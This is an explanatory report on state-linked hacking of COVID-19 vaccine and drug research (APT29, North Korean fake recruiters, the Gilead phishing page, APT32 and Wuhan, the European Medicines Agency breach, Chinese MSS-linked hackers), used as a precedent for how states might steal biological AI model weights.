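# State cyber espionage against pharmaceutical and biotech research as a precedent for the theft of biological AI models

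## What cyber espionage and biological AI models are

Cyber espionage is the secret copying of information from someone else's computer network. For well over a decade, governments, prosecutors and security companies have accused states, mainly China and Russia, of using it against drug companies, vaccine developers and medical universities. In the last few years, some organisations in the same field have acquired biological AI models, which are software trained on biological data to do tasks such as predicting a protein's shape or proposing a new protein. Developers give many of these models away but keep others private, and a foreign intelligence service might think a private model worth stealing.

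There is little direct evidence on whether states will steal biological AI models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of an AI model's weights (the numbers that make it work) as of December 2025. The argument therefore has to rest on an analogy with the theft of drug and vaccine research. That analogy needs care, because nearly everything the public knows about the espionage comes from the accusers, and because the word "model" covers both files that anyone can download and files that nobody outside one company has had access to.

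### Espionage, sabotage and extortion

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the American intelligence agencies. Its glossary of intrusions, *Cyber Threats to Elections*, defines cyber espionage as "the intentional clandestine acquisition of information from targeted networks" without altering the information or affecting anyone's access to it. Because the victim still has all its information, it may not notice the intrusion.

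Sabotage is different from espionage. ODNI reserves the word "attack" for attempts to degrade, destroy, disrupt or manipulate a system, and does not count deleting data merely to hide an intrusion. Eichensehr (2020), a legal scholar, uses "cyberattack" more broadly for any malicious intrusion, as ministers and newspapers generally do. A headline about an "attack" on a vaccine laboratory therefore usually refers to an attempt to copy its files.

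Criminals carry out most cyber extortion, usually with ransomware, which locks or encrypts the victim's files until the victim pays. A ransomware gang and a spy may enter a hospital network through the same unpatched server, and for the first few hours a defender may not be able to tell them apart.

American law also recognises the narrower offence of economic espionage. As Eichensehr notes, it requires the theft of a trade secret by someone who intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. A hacker who steals a drug formula only to sell it to a rival company does not commit this offence.

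How far an intrusion got matters as much as its purpose, and the everyday meanings of the terms used to describe this are misleading. In ODNI's usage, a system is "compromised" when it has, for example, installed the intruder's malicious software, and "exploited" only when the intruder goes on to do something there, such as collecting data. "Exfiltration" means moving the data out without the owner's permission. "Targeted", the word officials prefer, means that an attempt was made, whether or not it succeeded, so a government that accuses a foreign service of targeting ten vaccine developers has not claimed that it stole anything from them.

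Security companies often call a persistent, well-hidden team of hackers an APT, for "advanced persistent threat", but ODNI advises its own writers to avoid the label as too vague. A plainer term is "state-linked group", meaning a hacking team that investigators tie to a government, though the tie can be loose. *Persistent Enforcement* (2020), a law-journal article on criminal charges against hackers, describes a state's hackers as serving officers, independents or members of criminal groups, whose relationship with the state falls on a spectrum with outright delegation of specific missions at one end.

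### Who makes the accusation

Attribution is a judgement about who carried out or sponsored an intrusion. Rid and Buchanan, in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe it as reducing uncertainty on three levels. Zeltser, in *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, summarises these as the technical facts of the incident, the campaign and the team running it, and who is responsible and why that matters politically. Log files and malware samples can show that the same tools were used against two laboratories, but they cannot on their own establish that an intelligence officer ordered either break-in. Investigators need other evidence for that, and Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, lists human sources, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics alongside technical forensics. He adds that naming the party ultimately responsible is to a very large degree a legal and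 political matter as well as a factual one.

Almost every known case of pharmaceutical espionage became public through a government statement, a criminal charge, a security company's report or a press story with unnamed sources.

Governments have the best access to secret evidence but the least obligation to show it. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung of how states make these accusations, found that only some of them mention evidence or give a probability. Brian Egan, then legal adviser to the US State Department, said in 2016 that international law does not oblige a state to reveal its evidence before it acts, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and security. An outsider can therefore be sure that a government chose to accuse, but has to take most of the rest on trust. An accusation still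 carries some weight without published proof, because a false one would damage the government's credibility with its allies.

Criminal charges give more detail. An indictment must persuade a judge or grand jury that there is probable cause to believe a crime took place (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). An internal rule also requires American prosecutors to believe that the admissible evidence "will probably be sufficient to obtain and sustain a conviction" (quoted in Keitner, *Attribution by Indictment*, 2019). The first US indictment of state hackers, in May 2014, named five Chinese military officers, charged each with thirty-one counts and ran to fifty-six pages, with photographs. Even so, Rid and Buchanan judged that it did not reveal much technical evidence for the attribution, and China's foreign ministry called the charges fabricated.

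An indictment presents only the prosecution's case, because a grand jury hears only the prosecutor's side. Most accused hackers live where American police cannot reach them, so no defence lawyer cross-examines the witnesses. Su Bin, the owner of a Chinese aviation technology company, was an exception. Canadian police arrested him in 2014, and he pleaded guilty to charges over the theft of sensitive data. His plea is far stronger evidence than a charge alone.

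Private security companies are often the first to investigate an intrusion. According to the *Introduction to the Symposium on Cyber Attribution*, which summarises an argument of Eichensehr's, attributions by non-state bodies are often faster and more detailed than those of governments. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019), a conference paper from inside the industry, notes that companies often sell their reports through six-figure subscriptions, and that the descriptions of hackers in them vary with the research team's visibility, position and incentives. Companies see little beyond their customers' networks. They can usually say with more confidence that one team was behind several intrusions than who funds that team. *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution*, a paper by the vendor DomainTools, places attribution on a scale from describing only technical behaviour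 to naming the actor.

Press reports with unnamed sources are the hardest to weigh. When Britain, Canada and the United States accused a Russian group of targeting COVID-19 vaccine research in July 2020, The Independent reported that Oxford University and Imperial College London were believed to be among the targets, without saying who believed this. Fox and Kelion's BBC report, *Coronavirus*, noted that the British authorities had not specified which organisations were targeted or whether the hackers had taken anything. The Independent may well have had accurate information from an official, but readers cannot tell whether it did.

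Governments cite security companies in their statements, and officials brief newspapers, so three accounts of the same intrusion may all rely on a single investigator's findings.

### How sure is "almost certainly"?

Intelligence agencies use probability words in their judgements, and in Britain these words have fixed meanings. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the scale, which analysts call the probability yardstick.

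| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

Analysts use words because a bare figure such as 55% would suggest a precision that their evidence rarely supports.

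*APT29 targets COVID-19 vaccine development* (2020), an advisory from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described the group APT29 as "almost certainly part of the Russian intelligence services" and called it "highly likely" that the group meant to steal vaccine information. The accompanying press release, the UK Foreign Office's *UK condemns Russian Intelligence Services over vaccine cyber attacks* (2020), gave the probabilities as 95% or more for the group's identity and 80 to 90% for its purpose. The claim that Russian intelligence tried to steal vaccine research combines both judgments, so it is less certain than either one. If the first has up to a 5% chance of being wrong and the second up to 20%, the probability that both are right could be as low as 75% and cannot be higher than 90%.

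Analysts rate their confidence in a judgement separately from its probability. A rating of high, moderate or low confidence reflects how good the information is, how rigorously analysts tested it, and how complex or fast-changing the subject is. An analyst can judge something highly likely with low confidence, meaning that one new document might overturn the judgement. The 2020 press release gave the probabilities without a confidence rating.

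Attributions can also become more specific over time. The 2020 advisory placed APT29 within the Russian intelligence services without naming an agency. A later joint advisory, which New Zealand's NCSC shared with local organisations in *SVR cyber actors adapt tactics for initial cloud access*, linked the group to the foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Keitner observes that prosecutors phrase their attributions definitively, so an indictment can sound more certain than an agency's "almost certainly" without resting on better evidence.

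### What a life-science organisation has to steal

The NCSC said that in 2020 the hackers were after information and intellectual property on the development and testing of vaccines. That description could cover most of what a drug company, university laboratory or medicines regulator keeps on its servers, and a thief can use these items in very different ways.

Some stolen information is useful as soon as someone reads it. Correspondence shows who is working on what, what a company will charge and whom it is negotiating with, though it goes stale quickly. From unpublished results, a competitor can learn which compounds worked and which failed, and the failures are often just as useful. Trial data, the records of how patients fared, can show early whether a vaccine works. Regulatory files contain much of this together. A company applying for approval sends the authorities its trial results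 and a description of how it makes the product, so the regulator's network holds a second copy of the company's secrets.

Manufacturing methods are harder to use. Someone who steals a description of cell lines, temperatures, purification steps and quality tests still needs a factory, suitable raw materials and people who have done similar work. Economists use the term "absorption" for a buyer's or thief's ability to turn such knowledge into something that works, and for vaccines, doing so can be most of the work.

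Source code and trained models are the newest items. A laboratory's code cleans its data, runs its analyses and trains its models. A trained model is much easier for a thief to use than a vaccine recipe, because it runs on ordinary rented computers. Its output is a set of predictions, which someone still has to test in a laboratory.

### What a biological AI model does

Bengio and colleagues define biological AI tools as specialised models trained on biological data to make them more useful in science. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and was developed by Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind.

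A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does, such as cutting other molecules, carrying oxygen or letting a virus into a cell. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind described in full in 2021, takes the amino acid sequence as a string of letters, along with similar sequences from other organisms. The similar sequences help because positions that tend to change together in evolution often sit close together in the folded protein. The model predicts a three-dimensional position for each atom and gives a confidence score for each part of the prediction. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, does the same for proteins bound to DNA, RNA or small molecules such as drugs. Other models do the reverse, proposing a sequence that might produce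 a shape or function a scientist wants.

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from enormous quantities of text and answers in text. It can explain how a vaccine works or draft an email to a supplier. AlphaFold can do neither, and its output is a list of coordinates that means little to anyone without training. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, recall that biosecurity specialists at first distinguished two dangers: language models would give novices access to existing knowledge, and biological models would extend what experts could design. They think this distinction is becoming less clear, because language models that can carry out long tasks can now operate biological models for their users. A thief might therefore need fewer specialists than before to use a stolen biological model.

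A thief would copy the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model's predictions match known examples. The weights hold everything the model has learned, and anyone who has them, the accompanying code and enough computing power can run the model. AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million weights, which fit in a file of under 400 megabytes, so an intruder who can take a folder of scanned documents undetected can do the same with a model of that size.

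Whether a biological AI model is worth stealing depends on what went into training it. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost around $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. Its training data came from the Protein Data Bank, a collection of experimentally determined structures that took decades and about $12 billion to build. Because that collection is public, a state with competent engineers could have trained a similar model for less than many espionage operations presumably cost. The case for theft is stronger when the training data are private, because the weights are then the only trace of the underlying experiments that an outsider can get without stealing the data too.

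### Open, gated and unreleased models

The developer of an AI model decides who may have its weights. Bengio and colleagues describe seven levels of access to AI models, from "fully closed", where outsiders cannot interact with the model at all, to "fully open", where anyone may download the weights, code and training data and use them freely.

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so there is no reason to steal them. The developer of a gated model gives the weights to applicants it approves, typically academics who accept conditions on use. A hostile intelligence service can pose as an applicant or break into the network of any university that holds a copy. The developer of an unreleased model does not share the weights, so an intruder has to target the developer or whoever runs its computers.

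Many developers let outsiders use an unreleased model by sending it requests over the internet, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. The developer can then see what people ask for, limit how much they ask and refuse some requests. These controls don't apply to someone who has stolen the weights.

DeepMind has used each of these arrangements for AlphaFold. It published the weights of AlphaFold 2 for anyone to download. When it announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it kept the weights private and let scientists submit molecules through a website, up to a daily limit. In November 2024 it released the code and began giving the weights to academic researchers who applied. During the six months in between, a laboratory outside the company and its commercial partners would have had to rebuild or steal AlphaFold 3 to run it on its own machines, without a limit or anyone monitoring its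 queries.

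## How the pandemic made COVID-19 research a target for Russia, North Korea and others

In early 2020 almost every government wanted to know how the new coronavirus spread, what might treat it and who was closest to a vaccine. A small number of companies, universities and public agencies had the best answers, many of them unpublished. Intelligence services could use existing hacking teams to go after them. That year, governments, security companies and journalists accused Russian, North Korean, Iranian, Vietnamese and Chinese groups of trying to get COVID-19 information. Investigators already knew most of these groups from intrusions unrelated to medicine.

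None of the accusers in the cases below published an order telling hackers to pursue COVID-19 research, so outsiders have to infer one from whom the hackers approached and when.

### The joint advisory of 16 July 2020

The most authoritative accusation was a joint advisory by four agencies on APT29, the group also known as Cozy Bear or the Dukes. The NCSC and Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), judged that APT29 was almost certainly part of the Russian intelligence services. The American National Security Agency (NSA) agreed with that attribution and with the details. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American organisations to defend their networks, endorsed only the technical detail and the advice on protection. However, CSE's own press statement counted CISA among the partners that supported its assessment.

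The agencies also used different words for how likely it was that the hackers aimed to steal information and intellectual property on the development and testing of COVID-19 vaccines. The NCSC and CSE wrote "highly likely" in the advisory, CSE wrote "very likely" in its press statement, and the NSA wrote only "likely" in its press release. On the British scale, "likely" is one step below "highly likely". The difference is probably an accident of drafting, because the NSA had agreed with the details of the advisory, but someone who read only the American release would have seen a weaker claim.

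The agencies said the targets were "various organisations" in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom, but did not say how many. CSE described them slightly more broadly than the NCSC did, as organisations involved in COVID-19 response and recovery, including vaccine researchers.

The new information for specialists was the agencies' report that APT29 was using two custom malware programs, WellMess and WellMail, against organisations around the world, including vaccine developers. Custom malware helps investigators link intrusions because few people have it, but nobody had publicly connected either program with APT29 before that day, so outside analysts had no earlier record to check the connection against. They could use the technical traces in the advisory to search their own networks for the malware, but they had to rely on the agencies for the links from the malware to APT29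 and from APT29 to a Russian intelligence service.

The hackers used ordinary methods to get in. According to the agencies' advisory, as reproduced in a notice to staff at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the group scanned the internet-facing systems of particular organisations for known weaknesses, then attacked those weaknesses using code that others had already published. It also sent deceptive emails to collect staff passwords. The agencies wrote that the group "has been successful" in gaining initial footholds this way, but they did not say whether any were inside a vaccine developer. Gaining a foothold does not show that the group copied any data.

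The agencies did not claim that APT29 had obtained any vaccine research, or that Russia had copied a vaccine. An Associated Press story, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Britain, U.S., Canada accuse Russia of hacking coronavirus vaccine trials* (2020), called the warning unusually detailed but found it unclear whether the hackers had stolen anything useful. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, summarized the accusations in *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets* (2020). According to that summary, officials suggested that the attacks had not been hugely successful but were numerous enough to justify an international warning. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the advisory, which did not claim that any research was stolen.

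Intelligence officials saw the Russian campaign as an attempt to steal intellectual property rather than to disrupt research, according to the Associated Press report carried by WGBH (2020). The Alliance for Securing Democracy reports that the NSA believed the hackers wanted to speed up Russia's own vaccine. CSE, however, wrote that the activity served to hinder the response to the pandemic. Espionage can do this even when disruption isn't the aim, because a laboratory that finds an intruder has to stop and clean its network.

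APT29 added vaccine developers to its usual targets, which the agencies described as governments, diplomats, think tanks, healthcare and energy. Fox and Kelion wrote that investigators had implicated the group in the break-in at the US Democratic National Committee before the 2016 election, and that in 2017 it attacked Norway's Labour Party, two ministries and the national security service. It is hard to judge how much targeting vaccine research departed from the group's earlier work, because the agencies did not say how long healthcare had been among its targets. Chemistry World reported that the agencies concluded APT29 would probably continue to target vaccine research.

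The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, denied the allegations the same day. He told Russian news agencies that Russia had nothing to do with any attacks on British drug companies and research institutes, and that London had not backed its claims with proper evidence, according to Reuters' *Russian hackers trying to steal Covid-19 vaccine data, UK says* (2020). The complaint about evidence has some force, because the accusing agencies withheld so much. But the denial is weak evidence of innocence, since a guilty government would have said the same thing.

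### Microsoft's account and the fake recruiters

Four months later, Microsoft made a second accusation against Russia and added North Korea. The company runs email and login services for a large share of the world's organisations, so it sees many attempted break-ins that no government would. Its *Cyberattacks targeting health care must stop* (2020), published on 13 November, reported that three "nation-state actors" had attacked seven prominent companies researching COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, in Canada, France, India, South Korea and the United States. Most of the seven had vaccines in clinical trials, one helped to run trials, and another had developed a COVID-19 test. Several had contracts with, or investment from, agencies of democratic governments.

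The Russian group, which Microsoft calls Strontium, is separate from APT29. MSSP Alert, a trade publication, reports that it is also known as Fancy Bear and APT28, and that Microsoft had previously blamed it for attacks on about 200 organisations, including political campaigns and advocacy groups. If Microsoft and the three governments are right, at least two Russian groups with a background in political espionage targeted COVID-19 research in the same year.

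Strontium broke into accounts by guessing passwords thousands or millions of times. The two North Korean groups, Zinc and Cerium, used deception instead. Zinc's hackers posed as recruiters and sent fake job descriptions, while Cerium's posed as World Health Organization representatives and sent messages about COVID-19. Paganini (2020), in *Three APT groups have targeted at least seven COVID-19 vaccine makers*, identifies Zinc as the better-known Lazarus Group.

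Microsoft said that its products had blocked most of the attacks and that it had offered help where attacks succeeded. It did not name the seven companies or say how many attacks succeeded, which group was responsible for those, or what, if anything, the intruders took. It also published no technical evidence tying the groups to Russia and North Korea, so its account depends on its reputation and its unusually good data on login attempts worldwide.

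Microsoft had reasons to publish the post that week. Its president, Brad Smith, was appearing at the Paris Peace Forum to urge governments to affirm that international law protects healthcare. The post also described a Microsoft service that warns health organisations of attacks. Neither is a motive for inventing an attack, but both help to explain why the post discusses policy at length and gives little detail about the attacks.

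Two weeks later, Reuters reported that suspected North Korean hackers had tried in the preceding weeks to break into the systems of AstraZeneca, the British company making the vaccine developed at Oxford. The report cited two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, whose account appeared in The Tribune. The hackers posed as recruiters on LinkedIn and WhatsApp, approached staff with job offers, then sent them supposed job descriptions containing malicious code. This approach avoids company email filters, and an employee considering a new job has little reason to tell the security department. One source said the hackers had contacted a "broad set of people", including staff working on COVID-19. The sources did not think any of the attempts had succeeded.

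The recruiters and job descriptions closely match those Microsoft had described two weeks earlier for Zinc. Britain was not among Microsoft's five countries, so AstraZeneca, a British company, was probably an additional target of the same campaign. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists AstraZeneca and five other companies in its database entry *Targeting of companies involved in vaccine development* (2020) as suspected victims of North Korean hackers who posed as recruiters on WhatsApp and LinkedIn. The other five are Johnson & Johnson and Novavax in the United States, and Genexine, Shin Poong Pharmaceutical and Celltrion in South Korea.

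These six companies and Microsoft's seven do not make thirteen North Korean targets, because Russian hackers targeted some of Microsoft's seven, and the American and South Korean companies in the database may well be among the seven that Microsoft left unnamed. The database entry is also worded more strongly than the reporting on AstraZeneca. According to the entry, the hackers used the documents "to install malware on computers", whereas Reuters' sources described attempts that were not thought to have succeeded. The safest reading for the three South Korean firms is that North Korean hackers approached their employees, and Microsoft's separate mention of South Korea gives that some support.

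### The Gilead executive's email

In April 2020, hackers linked to Iran sent a fake email login page, designed to steal passwords, to a senior executive at Gilead Sciences, the American drug company that made remdesivir. Remdesivir was then the only treatment shown to help COVID-19 patients. The case was small, involving a single page, but outsiders could examine the evidence because a copy of the page survived on a public website used to check suspicious links. Reuters journalists found it there, and Fox Business ran their report as *Iran-linked hackers targeted Gilead Sciences*.

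Four researchers linked the attacks on Gilead to Iran. Ohad Zaidenberg of the Israeli company ClearSky, who had investigated the attacks, attributed them to an Iranian group that was impersonating journalists to get into the email of Gilead staff. Priscilla Moriuchi of Recorded Future, an American security company, said that a group of suspected Iranian hackers called Charming Kitten had used the same infrastructure before. Two others, who spoke anonymously because they did not have permission to speak, confirmed that the web domains and servers had links to Iran. Servers can change owners, and an impostor could rent the same ones, but several researchers agreed on evidence that anyone could retrieve, which is better support than most press reports of espionage offer.

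The evidence covers only the servers, however. Reuters could not establish whether the attempt had worked, who the hackers were working for or what they wanted. The executive handled legal and corporate affairs, so the inbox was more likely to hold contracts and lawyers' letters than laboratory results. Moriuchi argued that even staff email could give Iran an advantage in developing treatments, and Iran, which then had the highest death toll in the Middle East, clearly needed one. Remdesivir is therefore a plausible but unproven motive. Iran's mission to the United Nations denied any involvement and said the country's cyber activities were purely defensive.

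In the same week as the Gilead story, Britain and the United States warned that state-backed hackers were attacking drug companies and research institutes, but named no victims. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Gilead was one of them. An official at a European biotech company said that the industry was on "red alert" and that some firms were doing all their vaccine-trial work on computers not connected to the internet.

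### Vietnam's interest in Wuhan

Vietnam, which borders China, needed information about the outbreak before it could have any use for vaccine data. Analysts at Mandiant, an American security company then owned by FireEye, believed the group APT32 was collecting this information from the Chinese government. *Vietnamese Threat Actors APT32 Targeting Wuhan Government* (Henderson, Roncone et al., 2020) dates the campaign from 6 January 2020, when few people outside Wuhan had heard of the disease, to at least April.

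The first email went to China's Ministry of Emergency Management and contained a tracking link, which notifies the sender when the recipient opens the message. Hackers use such links to learn which addresses are in use and who is likely to open the next email, not to steal files. Henderson and colleagues then found similar links prepared for addresses in the Wuhan city government. They also recovered malware that displayed a Chinese-language copy of a *New York Times* article about travellers from Hubei, the province around Wuhan, while it loaded in the background. They had not recovered the full infection chain, and they did not report that any official's computer had been compromised.

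The report found that a server address APT32 used against Wuhan and the ministry had been in use in December, in a campaign that probably targeted countries in Southeast Asia. The group had moved equipment from one operation to another within a few weeks. Ben Read, an analyst at Mandiant and a co-author of the report, explained the shift to the South China Morning Post: "everyone is throwing everything they've got at it, and APT32 is what Vietnam has".

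The hackers may have been interested in the outbreak from the first week of January, but this is unproven. The subject line of the 6 January email was about a report on bids for office equipment and did not mention an illness. A neighbouring state with a long-standing interest in Chinese government business might have sent such an email in any January. The evidence for a pandemic motive is the choice of recipients, the later focus on Wuhan and the travellers article, and it gets stronger as the campaign goes on.

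Vietnam dismissed the accusation as groundless. *APT32 attacks on Chinese government (2020)*, a case summary by CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, finds it unclear whether the intrusions helped Vietnam's public health response.

### The European Medicines Agency breach

Hackers also targeted a regulator, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in Amsterdam, rather than the owners of the information as in the earlier cases. The agency evaluates medicines for the European Union and, like any regulator, keeps a copy of applicants' data. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that in December 2020 the agency was about to decide on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, would decide on Moderna's in January, and was also reviewing those of Oxford-AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson. Its network therefore held confidential files from four competing vaccine projects, and the companies had no say in the agency's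 security.

On 9 December the European Medicines Agency announced that it had suffered a cyberattack. Its first statement gave neither the date of the intrusion nor its target, according to the AFP report in SecurityWeek, which added that the Dutch national police's high-tech crime team was helping to investigate. Pfizer and BioNTech said in a joint statement, quoted in Security Affairs' *EMA*, that the agency had told them that day that an intruder had accessed documents from their vaccine application on one of the agency's servers. *Cyberattack* (Mezher, 2021) noted that Moderna later acknowledged that documents from its own submission had also been accessed. The investigation found that the breach was limited to a single software application and that the intruders had mainly looked for data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines.

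On 12 January 2021, the European Medicines Agency confirmed that some of the documents stolen from it were on the internet. *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet*, an analyst's note from the Dutch Ministry of Health written late that month, describes the leaked material based on reporting by the investigative site Follow the Money. The leak contained about 20 documents, some 900 pages in all, dating from the second half of November. They included emails of the agency's most senior managers, confidential reports by its scientists and presentations by Pfizer and BioNTech. According to Follow the Money, they showed that staff still had questions about the vaccine at that stage and felt heavy pressure from the European Commission to approve it quickly. They did not show whether the questions remained unanswered or whether the pressure had shortened the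 review.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) first said, on 15 January, that the perpetrators had manipulated some of the correspondence before publishing it, "in a way which could undermine trust in vaccines". Ten days later, EMA officials gave a milder, more precise account. They said the individual emails were authentic, but the perpetrators had selected and combined data from different users, assembled screenshots from several mailboxes and added their own titles. Follow the Money asked for evidence of the manipulation, but the agency refused, citing the police investigation, so outsiders could not judge how misleading the published files were.

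This goes beyond espionage as ODNI defines it. A spy who wants a lasting advantage keeps the theft secret, but publication let the agency and the companies see which papers had been exposed. The ministry's analyst thought that if the files had been manipulated, the obvious purpose was to discredit the agency and the vaccines it was assessing. Money did not seem to be the aim, or at least not the only one. The leak seems to have had little effect in the Netherlands, where sceptics shared the story among themselves and willingness to be vaccinated was rising.

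The evidence of who carried out the breach is weaker than the evidence of what they took. Some newspapers had pointed to Russia because the files appeared on a Russian website, which is a poor reason, since people of any nationality can post on one. The ministry's analyst wrote that undermining trust in authorities is a method that suits states, but that nobody could say with certainty who was behind the breach. On 6 March 2021 the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant*, citing sources close to the investigation, blamed a Russian intelligence agency and Chinese spies, as Reuters (2021) reported. The newspaper described two separate intrusions. Gizmodo's *Chinese and Russian Hackers Reportedly Stole Vaccine Data from European Drug Regulator* reports that Chinese hackers got in through a German university during the first half of 2020, and that Russian hackers followed later in the year, got past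 the agency's two-step login and kept their access for more than a month.

The newspaper's sources said that the Russians had mostly wanted to know which countries were buying the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine and in what quantities. The July advisory had described a different aim, which concerned the development and testing of vaccines. The Week's *How Russian hackers went after the world’s coronavirus vaccine secrets* cites *MIT Technology Review*'s observation that the vaccines' composition was mostly public, while details of manufacture and supply agreements were worth stealing. The interest in buyers also makes sense because a state that hopes to sell or donate its own vaccine can use a list of its rival's customers immediately, without a laboratory.

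The sources were close to the police investigation and may well have been right. But the agency confirmed only that there was an inquiry, and it had not publicly named a culprit when the story appeared. The evidence of theft is stronger for this breach than for the activity described in the APT29 advisory, but the evidence of who was responsible is weaker.

### Did the pandemic redirect the hackers?

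Some of these groups might have attacked the same organisations anyway, and the attacks may have drawn more notice in 2020 because more people were watching. Microsoft began offering its warning service to health organisations that April, and 195 had enrolled by November. Agencies and journalists were looking for attacks on vaccine developers, and an attempt on Novavax made international news, when in 2019 it might have appeared only in a private report. None of the accusers compared the number of attacks on these companies with the number a year earlier, so they did not measure how much of the apparent increase was real.

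The subject of a phishing email can also mislead investigators about the sender's aim. Cerium's emails mentioned COVID-19 because in 2020 almost everybody would open a message about it, and hackers with no interest in medicine used the same lure. The only clue to the sender's aim is the choice of recipients, and even that is ambiguous when, as at AstraZeneca, they worked throughout the company.

The choice of targets still makes it more likely that states redirected existing hacking groups to COVID-19 research. Within a year, groups linked to five countries, with different habits and political aims, all targeted organisations that held scarce information about the disease. They used methods they already had, such as guessing passwords and posing as journalists or recruiters, and the group linked to Vietnam reused a server from its previous operation. Sending a deceptive email to a vaccine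 company is no harder than sending one to a foreign ministry. A state can therefore start targeting a new field within weeks, so an organisation gets little protection from having been ignored so far.

Only at the European Medicines Agency did outsiders get to see stolen files.

| Accused | Target | Date | Who attributes it | Theft or attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 (Russia) | Organisations developing vaccines in Canada, the UK and the US | Throughout 2020; announced 16 July | NCSC and CSE; NSA agreed | Attempts; no theft claimed |
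| Strontium (Russia), Zinc and Cerium (North Korea) | Seven unnamed companies in five countries | Months before 13 November 2020 | Microsoft | Mostly blocked; no theft reported |
| Suspected North Korean hackers | AstraZeneca | Weeks before 27 November 2020 | Two unnamed sources, in The Tribune | Attempts, not thought successful |
| North Korean hackers | Johnson & Johnson, Novavax, Genexine, Shin Poong, Celltrion | Reported November 2020 | Council on Foreign Relations database | Attempts; no theft reported |
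| Iran-linked hackers | An executive at Gilead Sciences | April 2020 | ClearSky, Recorded Future and two unnamed researchers, in Fox Business | Attempt; outcome unknown |
| APT32 (Vietnam) | China's Ministry of Emergency Management and the Wuhan government | January to at least April 2020 | Henderson and colleagues | Attempts; no theft reported |
| A Russian intelligence agency | European Medicines Agency | Late 2020; disclosed 9 December | Unnamed sources of *De Volkskrant*, in Gizmodo | Theft shown; about 900 pages published |
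| Chinese spies | European Medicines Agency | First half of 2020 | The same unnamed sources | Break-in alleged; no theft shown |

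## How Chinese intelligence officers are alleged to have directed hackers at COVID-19 research

American prosecutors allege that an intelligence officer in Shanghai told a hacker which scientists' mailboxes to take from a university in Texas, and that the hacker later reported that he had them. Those who accused Russia, North Korea, Iran and Vietnam published no such orders. The allegation against China became public only in 2025. The US government's 2020 accusations against China were much vaguer, and some journalists made them sound stronger than they were.

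### The notice of May 2020

On 13 May 2020, two months before the allied advisory on APT29, the FBI and CISA warned American laboratories about China. *People's Republic of China (PRC) Targeting of COVID-19 Research Organizations* announced that the FBI was investigating "the targeting and compromise" of organisations doing COVID-19 research. The agencies blamed hackers affiliated with China and "non-traditional collectors", a counterintelligence term for people who gather information without being intelligence officers, such as visiting researchers or business partners. They therefore advised laboratories to watch their own staff as well as their networks.

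The word "compromise" implied that some of the break-ins had worked. The agencies were more careful about theft, which they called "potential", writing that the hackers had been "attempting" to obtain intellectual property and public health data on vaccines, treatments and testing. They did not name a victim, a hacking group or a Chinese agency, and they published no technical evidence that outsiders could check. "PRC-affiliated" could describe a serving officer or a freelancer hoping to sell to the Chinese government.

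The notice advised organisations to assume that press coverage of their COVID-19 work would bring "increased interest and cyber activity", which shows that the agencies thought the hackers used news reports to pick targets. An indictment two months later gave examples of such targeting.

### Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi

On 21 July 2020, American prosecutors unsealed charges against two Chinese men, Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi. The Justice Department's press release, *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*, describes a hacking campaign of more than ten years against hundreds of companies, governments, organisations and individual activists in at least eleven countries. Targeted industries included defence, solar energy, games software, medical devices and pharmaceuticals. Prosecutors allege that the pair took terabytes of data. Investigators first discovered the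 hacking on computers at Hanford, a US Department of Energy site in Washington state.

The two men allegedly worked both for themselves and for the MSS. According to the indictment, they worked with the ministry, received its help and operated with its "acquiescence". That term suggests that officers knew about the private thefts and let them continue, which is a looser arrangement than employment. The Justice Department identified one of their contacts as "MSS Officer 1", from the ministry's Guangdong branch.

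Some of the alleged thefts make sense only as private business. Fortune (2020) reported that Li stole one company's source code, then emailed the company and threatened to publish the code unless it paid him $15,000 in Bitcoin. Other alleged thefts involved material with few private buyers. The data allegedly stolen for the MSS covered military satellites, high-powered microwave and laser systems and a defence against chemical weapons, according to Michigan Public (2020). The pair also passed on passwords for the email accounts of Chinese dissidents, at least one of whom the authorities later arrested, according to Kissick (2020), in *Justice Department Charges Two Chinese Nationals with COVID-Related Hacking*.

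In return, an MSS officer helped Li break into servers with a zero-day exploit for a popular web browser, according to *US DoJ charged two Chinese hackers working with MSS* (Paganini, 2020). Zero-day exploits, which attack a flaw before the software's maker has a fix for it, are scarce and expensive. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, told Fortune that using such hackers was "a way to get talent without putting them in uniform". He thought China had copied the idea from Russia.

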